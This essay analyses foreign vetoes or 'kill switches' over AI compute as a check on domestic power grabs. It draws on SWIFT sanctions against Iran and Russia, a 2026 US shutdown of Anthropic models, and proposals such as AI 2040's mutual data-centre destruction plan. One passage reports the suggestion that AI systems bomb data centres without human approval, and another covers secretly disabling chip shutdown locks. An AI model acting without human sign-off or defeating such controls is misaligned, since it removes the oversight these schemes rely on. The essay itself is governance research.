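Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe two ways a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit this. It can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, and it can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders.

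Farrell and Newman's theory predicts that a state can exploit a hub more than once, but that the more it does so, the harder others will work to avoid the hub. Users are locked in only while the benefits of staying outweigh the drawbacks. Farrell and Newman think the greatest danger to American power is that allies will leave, because European countries control some of the hubs and could plausibly build others.

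The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks but doesn't move the money itself. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. A bank that dislikes SWIFT gains little by leaving on its own, because the banks it deals with still use it.

The cases that follow are sanctions, to which neither Iran nor Russia consented.

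### Iran, twice

In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. SWIFT's chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". The order cut off Iran's major banks, including the central bank, from the international payment system. Regaining access became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement lifted the ban.

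In 2018 the United States left that agreement and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. The EU objected, but SWIFT cut off important Iranian banks again. The same switch had worked twice against Iran in six years, and between the two cutoffs, the promise of restored access helped produce the agreement.

The 2018 cut strained relations with allies, as Farrell and Newman would expect. Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels that Washington couldn't block. Britain, France and Germany set up one such channel, INSTEX, for trade with Iran, but it proved almost useless, handling a single transaction before they closed it in 2023.

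### Russia's way round

Western governments talked of cutting Russia off from SWIFT after it seized Crimea in 2014, and the threat alone was enough for its central bank to begin building its own messaging system, SPFS, that year. President Putin said the Americans were "quite simply cutting the branch they are sitting on". Talk of chip tracking was likewise enough to alarm China's regulator.

Russia then had eight years to prepare, but losing access to SWIFT still did damage. The EU disconnected seven banks in March 2022 and more later. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025) counts 93 disconnected institutions, none of which had returned. It reports that Russian users sent 18 million SWIFT messages in 2024, down from about 157 million in 2021, a figure calculated from its percentages. Ukraine is not a neutral source,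 and part of the fall came from Russian banks moving their domestic messages off SWIFT.

SPFS has almost completely replaced SWIFT within Russia. Since October 2023 Russian banks have had to use it or a similar Russian system for domestic messages, and the central bank's governor has said it carries more than 98 percent of them, according to TASS. SPFS has stalled abroad, though. It had 440 members in 2022, according to Rappler, and 584 at the end of 2024, of which TASS counted 177 as foreign. Membership then fell to 579 at the end of 2025 and 573 by mid-2026, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). Traffic fell 11 percent in 2025, and the central bank attributes this to several large banks temporarily using another of the central bank's systems.

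Foreign banks had good reasons to stay away from SPFS. The system only carries messages, as the Bank of Russia explains, so two banks can use it properly only if they already have a way to settle payments with each other. Joining also became riskier in 2024. In June the EU barred its banks outside Russia from using SPFS, and in November the US Treasury warned other foreign banks that it might treat joining as a red flag.

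Many middlemen rescued Russian trade. A Russian importer pays an agent in roubles, and the agent's partner abroad pays the supplier in local currency, so no bank transfer has to leave Russia. A 2026 *Forbes* article by Dara-Abasi Ita, translated by the Russian state outlet InoSMI, describes how agents' fees fell. Before 2024, agents took 10 to 20 percent and often couldn't guarantee that the money would arrive. One Russian bank estimates that the average fee is now 2 percent or less. The largest agent, A7, says it handles almost a fifth of Russian companies' cross-border payments. These figures come from firms that sell the service, but the trend is believable.

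Leverage over Russia therefore wore away over about four years. That would be plenty of time for a compute keyholder, since a power grab may be over in weeks. The domestic figure is more worrying, because Russia became independent fastest in payments inside its own borders, and a president who wants to track his opponents needs his machines to work only at home. But chips are much harder to replace than messaging software.

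### China's alternative, and the banks that stayed

If the cuts had destroyed trust everywhere, banks with no dispute with the West should have left too. Their obvious alternative is CIPS, China's payment system for its own currency. Lianhe Zaobao's *RMB Clearing Demand on the Rise* (2025) reported that CIPS handled more than 175 trillion yuan in 2024, 42.6 percent more than the year before, and that Singapore's three major banks were joining.

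Growth has been less steady in 2026. FXC Intelligence reports that CIPS averaged a record 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) a day in March, after American attacks on Iran, which was 20 percent more than a year earlier. By May the average had fallen to 674 billion yuan, only 5 percent above May 2025. CIPS had 1,791 member institutions at the end of March, 194 of them connected directly, while SWIFT had more than 11,000.

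CIPS and SWIFT are less like rivals than the membership figures suggest, because CIPS still relies on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large share of its payments. In June 2026 the yuan accounted for less than 3 percent of payments through SWIFT, and the dollar for 51 percent. Not all the new users fear sanctions. Bankers and economists quoted in *Cross-border payment system gains more ground on surging global demand* (Zhou, 2026) say that foreign companies want to reduce currency risk and manage their cash better.

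Most banks, then, have taken some precautions but stayed on SWIFT. This counts against the strict claim that a kill switch works only once, but it may overstate how reusable a compute veto would be. Banks stay on SWIFT because other banks do, whereas a data centre runs just as well if every neighbouring country uses different chips. Farrell and Newman themselves say that a market without a central hub, such as oil, is hard to use as a weapon. Host states would stay with locked chips because other suppliers are scarce, and that scarcity could end even though SWIFT's advantage has lasted.

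The panopticon effect gives hosts a separate reason to leave. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. A keyholder who approves each large job would see much of what a host's government does with its computers, and some hosts might object to that more than to the veto.

### What people did after June 2026

The closest test in AI is the US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which stopped two models but no chips. Many people outside the United States saw the order as the realization of an old fear. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, called it the first time Washington had effectively used the "kill switch" that Europeans worried about. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told *Fortune* that dependence on American technology was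 something "we have always known, but never really felt". This is the reaction we would expect to a first use if the single-use argument is right.

Within days, a European Commission spokesman called the order another illustration of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to New Space Economy's *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the shutdown a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. The debate also revived in India, Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) reported in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*.

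At the same time, whatever their long-term plans, Britain and the EU were lobbying Washington for exemptions to get the models back, according to Chandler (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*.

Government spending prompted by the shutdown is much harder to find. The Commission published the EU's Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers cloud computing, AI, chips and open-source software, on June 3, nine days before the order. The boom in sovereign AI projects that CNAS counted was also under way by the first quarter of the year. The shutdown can't have caused either, but it probably made such plans easier to defend.

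Almost three-quarters of 1,500 firms in Britain, France and Germany feared an American kill switch as much as a ransomware attack, according to a survey by Proton, a Swiss technology company, reported in TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* in August. Proton sells alternatives to American services, so it had an interest in that answer. Fewer than half of the firms had a tested, documented plan for a cut-off, and 67.8 percent said they would move to a sovereign provider if someone used the switch. Washington had just used one, but on two AI models, not on the cloud services most of these firms depend on.

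Buyers seem to be asking different questions. New Space Economy lists questions about whether a customer can move to another model, end a contract early or run a model on its own machines. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, from the British industry group NEPIC, advises readers on preparing for a sudden loss of service. Some reports describe customers switching suppliers, though in cybersecurity rather than AI. Hale (2026), in *European firms are ditching US cybersecurity firms*, cites a report that sovereignty is becoming a "buying decision".

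The easiest way around an order like June's is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Melious, which offers more than 60 of them on European servers, points out in *The Fable 5 shutdown and who holds the off-switch* that no foreign government can switch off a copy already running there. It concedes that export rules could still stop developers from releasing new ones. The piece is a sales pitch, so it is evidence that alternatives are available, but not of how many customers switched. Open weights also don't protect against a lock on the chips, which would stop a downloaded model as surely as one of Anthropic's, and hosts can replace a foreign model far more easily than a foreign chip.

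Six months is too short to settle the matter, because Russia's middlemen took longer than that to become cheap. So far the reaction in AI resembles that in finance, with much alarm, some precautions and little evidence of departure.

### Making a second use possible

Suppose that of the 25 the judge loses in leverage, only 5 is with the host she stops, and the other 20 comes from frightening other governments. If she could stop the host without frightening them, her total loss would fall from 35 to 15, and she would need to be only 30 percent sure before acting, instead of 70. Her decision therefore depends heavily on how other governments see the stop.

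Host states will find it easier to stay calm if they can read the rules beforehand. If the chips stop only when a certified election winner can't take office, a host knows that a tariff dispute won't stop them. The June order had no such rules. Rozenshtein argued at the time that if Washington means to switch models on and off, Congress should set real standards and a defined process. He also thought the government had reason to settle quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

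Prompt restoration has a similar effect. Fable 5 came back before most customers could have replaced it, and Iran's experience shows that a keyholder can bargain by promising to reconnect. But if everyone expects the stop to be short, the president knows how long he has to hold out. The judge would do better to tie the restart to an event, such as the winner taking office, than to a date.

A narrow stop would frighten other host states less than a national blackout would. If the judge could stop the interior ministry's machines and leave the hospitals' machines running, fewer governments would see her as a danger to their own citizens. But a narrow stop is easier to evade, because the president would try to move his surveillance work onto the hospitals' machines.

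None of this helps much if hosts can easily buy equivalent chips without a lock. If 10 percent of hosts leave after each use, 59 percent remain after five uses, and the veto is still worth having. If half leave each time, only 3 percent remain. The scarcity of advanced chips should keep the rate low for some years, so the judge might act several times before too few hosts remain for the veto to matter.

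Other people can also use up that trust. Farrell and Newman have since argued in *Foreign Affairs* that other states, starting with China, now use chokepoints too, so the harm from retaliation, which the model sets at 10, may be growing. And a government in Jakarta or Brasília that watches Washington cut off banks, models and court officials is unlikely to treat a judge who acts only against coups as a separate case. Hosts may leave before she ever uses her switch if her country uses its other switches freely.

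## What kind of foreign veto might a host country accept?

A host government will keep a foreign veto longer if it gets something in return. In the opening scene, the president's country gave a foreign judge power over its machines but got no matching power over anyone else's, no extra chips and no say in her decisions. Other designs offer better terms. Two countries can hold vetoes over each other's compute, or many countries can share a system in which a minority of them can stop anyone's compute. The machines can also be located abroad or owned jointly by several countries.

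We can compare these designs by asking whether the host would agree, whether the keyholder would act, whether the veto would survive if the host tried to seize the machines, and whether somebody could abuse it. The answers draw on proposals, criticism of them, and a few cases of foreign-held assets, such as land registers and gold.

### A veto in each direction

The most detailed mutual veto is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China come to fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve too fast for anyone to control. The two governments slow the research, delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) from 2030 to 2040.

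Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Washington and Beijing would jointly control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The forecasters expect the two governments to find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect.

But both countries keep building compute, which makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous every year. Tom Davidson calculates the effect in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 25 times faster than it would have without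 the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster.

The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country could therefore destroy what the other had built since the deal, which the forecasters call mutually assured compute destruction. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival, so each country would need the other's permission to keep running them. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the buildings, and the United States could do the same to China. An attack on an isolated site in a third country should be less likely to start a war than an attack on either country's soil.

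This largely answers the complaint that countries with vetoes wouldn't accept one themselves. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on another advantage. A few governments could each trigger a shutdown, but it would hit everybody, so none could cut off its enemies and exempt itself.

Mongolia and Canada would get much less out of it, although they would host the machines. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats them as convenient locations. Another commentator whom Zvi quotes can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially since Canada is an easy target for the United States. Zvi thinks they would accept if the money were good enough. Other countries would join as observers with little voting power,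 in exchange for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

### Nothing between shouting and destruction

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on what would happen before anyone destroyed anything. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping gives way. The critic asks whether the plan, without a procedure for settling such disputes, is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." Countries usually sign agreements to replace such contests with a procedure, the critic points out, as the World Trade Organization's members did for trade disputes.

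The same critic doubts that either side would know when to act. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it. A dangerous AI breakthrough would be harder to confirm, because experts would disagree about the evidence and could conclude only that one might have happened. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) had raised a similar difficulty with an earlier proposal, under which states would deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. If the signal is vague, each government also has to worry that the other will use its power for an unrelated reason. China might decide that it could do without the chips more easily than the United States could, or an unstable American president might act on impulse.

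Small violations raise the opposite problem, because most violations will go unpunished if the only penalty is ruinous. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader imagined an Indian company that publishes too little about a new training method. By the time American officials understand what the company did, competitors have copied the method and nobody thinks the violation is worth a diplomatic fight.

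In reply to the critique, one of the plan's authors wrote that the team had debated how much structure to prescribe and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one that worked. The author added that even the loose version, with open research, mutual destruction and case-by-case bargaining, would be a significant improvement on the present. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers no deal at all, but it does less to persuade a leader to sign. As the critic answered, the leader would be exchanging a diffuse danger from AI for a definite one from his greatest rival.

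Davidson worries most about whether the keyholder would act. Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack would instead prevent enforcement, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. China would fare worse. By 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. Each would also have a reserve beyond the other's reach, in the proportions that existed before the deal, when the United States had 80 percent and China 8. Mutual destruction would leave each country with only its reserve, cutting China's compute from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval, which would remove the hesitation but also the last human who might notice a mistake.

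He also thinks a country planning to cheat could defeat the veto by secretly disabling the shutdown mechanism in its chips, then flying in troops to defend the sites. He would therefore keep American forces well away from Mongolia and Chinese forces away from Canada.

### Would Plan A stop a president at home?

A president could cancel an election using only AI systems that the deal allows, and China would have no violation to punish. China seems very unlikely to give up its own data centres for the sake of American voters. If it threatened to, the threat would give the president a strong pretext for emergency rule. The president would also have the American reserve, which is outside China's control.

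The scenario instead relies on openness to protect against power grabs. AI companies would publish how they train their models, which should make secret loyalties easier to find. Several companies in several countries would reach the same level, so no leader would control the only powerful AI. One commenter on the critique objected that the US and Chinese governments could agree to leave out whatever limits their own power. One of the plan's authors replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them still democratic, would be far better than a single global dictator.

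The author is right about that comparison, but the commenter identifies a weakness that matters to anyone worried about a domestic power grab. Two governments that both want more power at home would do a poor job of protecting each other's citizens. A mutual veto between, say, Canada and the Netherlands looks more promising, because each might care whether the other held its elections.

### Thirty percent of the members

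The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, another proposal from 2026, would spread the veto much more widely. A new international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced compute at a few remote, closely monitored sites and supervise AI development there. Its structure would follow the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries began to run their coal and steel industries jointly in 1952. Members could switch off compute anywhere if enough of them agreed. The strategy gives about 30 percent as an illustration, but the threshold could be higher, perhaps above half. In an extreme case, any state with suitable missiles could also bomb a site on its own.

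The low threshold is supposed to keep any coalition from protecting a dangerous project by agreeing to ignore it, and to keep a single country or a handful of countries from shutting down an innocent one. The claim about collusion is strong. In an organisation with 50 members, 15 votes would stop the compute, so a president who wanted to prevent that would need 36 members not to vote for it.

The claim about abuse is weaker because countries vote in blocs. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined, 58 votes would be enough, and the African Union alone includes 54 of them. By most counts, democracies and autocracies each make up well over 30 percent of the world's states, so either group could switch off the other's compute. A democracy that had angered enough governments over tariffs or a war could lose its compute without any power grab.

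A larger membership would help if countries really decided separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member has a 20 percent chance of voting to stop an innocent country and a 40 percent chance of voting to stop a real power grab.

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping an innocent country | Chance of stopping a real power grab |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32% | 83% |
| 15 of 50 | 6% | 95% |

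The larger organisation does better in both columns, but only because the 30 percent threshold falls between the two voting rates. If members were so loyal to their allies that only 20 percent would vote to stop a real power grab, the larger organisation would almost never act. If its 50 members voted in five blocs, it would behave more like an organisation of five.

Under this design, soldiers entering the data centre could be met with missiles, whereas the judge had no way to respond to them. The missiles also make this about the least reassuring design a host could sign. The strategy would have countries such as France announce in advance what they would do if others kept developing advanced AI outside the system, starting with milder measures such as trade restrictions and ending, as a last resort, with strikes. Its author calls this a warning, not a threat, and is unsure whether it would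 do more good than harm. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, so a host's consent obtained this way might not be valid.

The organisation would also offer compute quotas that better reflect each country's population and needs, which might appeal to India or Nigeria. The United States would have the most to lose, because it has far more compute than its population would justify.

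### Servers in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps many of its public records only in digital form. After a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, its officials wanted the state to keep functioning even if an enemy occupied the country. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of vital records, such as the land and population registers, in a data centre belonging to Luxembourg's government. This "data embassy" has immunity similar to that of a diplomatic mission, though it isn't one. Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search the premises without Estonia's permission.

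Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. A 2018 law in Bahrain lets foreign customers' data stay under their own country's law while stored in a Bahraini data centre. In 2023, India's finance minister offered to host other countries' data embassies. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the Saudi regulator published in April 2025, comes closest to covering AI compute. It would let a foreign government have a data centre in the kingdom under that government's own law, with immunities like an embassy's.

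If the president in the opening scene had his data centre in Luxembourg, his soldiers couldn't reach it. Nobody would need a chip that could withstand tampering by a state laboratory, because Luxembourg could turn off the electricity. Hosting abroad solves the hardest technical problem with a foreign veto, provided the president has no large stock of chips at home and no copy of the model weights to run on them.

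However, a data embassy's immunity is meant to stop Luxembourg from interfering, so Luxembourg would have to break its promise to Estonia's government to help Estonia's citizens. A data embassy that also served as a veto would need a written exception, such as one allowing Luxembourg to cut the power if the certified winner of an election couldn't take office.

A foreigner who holds the machines also has more ways to abuse the arrangement. The judge could only stop the chips, whereas a foreign landlord could raise the rent, refuse to release the machines until its demands were met, or keep them. Encryption might protect the files, but the owner could still lose the hardware.

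Venezuela's gold shows how a foreigner who holds an asset may have to decide who speaks for its owner. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president. The Bank of England held about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold and didn't release it to Nicolás Maduro, who still controlled the country. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British courts had to accept their own government's choice of president. Because the Bank already had the gold, it could withhold it immediately without a technical lock, but the decision that mattered was the ministers' choice of whom to recognise. Maduro stayed in power for years without the gold, though he would probably have found it harder to manage without the computers that ran his police.

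Small countries with dangerous neighbours have already agreed to store their records abroad. Cost and speed may persuade other countries to host AI data centres abroad too. In a Carnegie Endowment study (2026), Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a data centre one year sooner. They rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive locations, largely because big projects move fastest there. A country with slow permits and a weak grid might therefore save money by putting its data centres in the Gulf. But the Gulf states are monarchies, so it would be odd for another country to rely on them to defend its elections.

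### A share in a machine nobody could buy alone

The European Union and a group of European countries paid for LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. Half of its capacity goes to the EU's supercomputing programme, and the countries divide the rest according to what they contributed. Small members such as Estonia get time on a machine they could hardly have afforded alone. LUMI has no foreign veto, but benefits like these could persuade a country to accept one. In the earlier model of the host's choice, a host tolerated a more credible veto because it would lose such benefits if it left. MacAskill's shared AGI project would rely on similar benefits to attract countries.

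A member that seized the machines on its soil and was expelled would lose compute if it hosted less of the shared pool than it used. A country that hosted 5 percent and used 10 percent would be left with half as much compute as before, while one that hosted 50 percent and used 30 percent would have more. Members' shares of hosting and of use each add up to 100 percent, so if some members host less than they use, others must host more, and those others have the least reason to stay. In MacAskill's plan, the United States is the most likely to be such a member. The pool could put the surplus machines in countries outside it, under agreements like Estonia's, but those countries might then seize them.

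Partners in a pool have mixed incentives to act against a host. They would lose some of their own compute by stopping the host's site, but they could move their urgent work to the pool's other sites, which the president couldn't do.

Partners can also shut a member out. In the 1970s, the shah's government in Iran lent $1 billion towards Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, in return for the right to 10 percent of its output. After the 1979 revolution the two sides fell out over contracts and money, and Iran never received any of the uranium, although France eventually repaid the loan. Many people were glad that Iran didn't get it, but a government deciding whether to put money into a foreign data centre would see a risk that its partners could withhold the compute it had paid for.

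| Design | Would the host agree? | Would the keyholder act? | Would it survive seizure? | Could someone abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China mutual destruction | Only if both fear AI more than each other | Doubtful, and very unlikely over a cancelled election | Probably, if the rival acts within hours | Yes, because the signal is vague |
| Off-switch for 30 percent of members | Some smaller states might; the United States probably wouldn't | Fairly likely if members decide separately | Probably, with missiles as a last resort | Yes, by a large bloc |
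| Hosting abroad | Small, threatened states already do for records | Only if the treaty allows it and the landlord cares | Yes | Yes, quite easily |
| Pooled ownership | Likely where a country can't afford its own | Perhaps, if work can move elsewhere | Only with a separate lock, though most members would lose by trying | Yes, by shutting a member out |

### What makes a veto easier to accept

Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, outside help with disputes and a right to withdraw, and treat anything as large as Plan A as a distant possibility. A protective veto could start the same way, but almost everything that makes it easier to sign also makes it easier for a president to evade.

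The clearest case of a veto that a host country might accept is a reciprocal one. A country that holds a key to its partner's machines can't easily call the arrangement colonial, but both countries will hesitate to use their vetoes because the other can retaliate. A ring would reduce this problem. Canada could hold the key to Dutch compute, the Netherlands the key to Japan's, and Japan the key to Canada's, so that no country could directly shut down the compute of the country that had shut down its own. If Canada shut down Dutch compute, the Dutch could still ask Japan to shut down Canada's, or retaliate over trade.

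A host country is reassured if the veto can be used only after narrowly defined events, though a careful autocrat can avoid triggering it. Buterin suggests a similar approach to slowing AI down, in which both sides agree in advance which alarming events would justify drastic action. People who think the events will never happen can sign alongside people who are sure they will. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have a long history of ignoring red lines that once seemed obvious.

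An expiry date lets a country try a veto without binding later generations. According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 6 percent a year, so negotiators should probably plan for the deal to end even without an expiry date. But if the scheme lapses unless parliament renews it every five years, a president with a loyal majority can escape it by doing nothing. If the operating licence for the compute expires instead, doing nothing would shut the compute down.

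A host will also want a domestic share in every decision, so that no foreigner can stop its machines alone. That share might be safer with a minority in parliament than with the courts or the government, which a determined president would take over first. The minority could ask the foreign judge who holds the key to act. In France, 60 members of either chamber can send a new law to the Constitutional Council, and a treaty could give a similar number the right to call on the judge. She would then be responding to elected citizens of the host state, which answers much of the objection to a foreigner choosing sides. If the treaty counted everyone who won a seat at the last certified election, the president couldn't cancel their right by dissolving parliament, but he could still block a request by arresting enough of them.

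Benefits that end if the host leaves the arrangement weaken protection the least, because they give the host a reason to stay without limiting when the keyholder can act. But they work slowly, so they may keep a president from planning a coup but won't stop one that has begun. They also matter least to the countries with the most compute to misuse, because those countries need them least.
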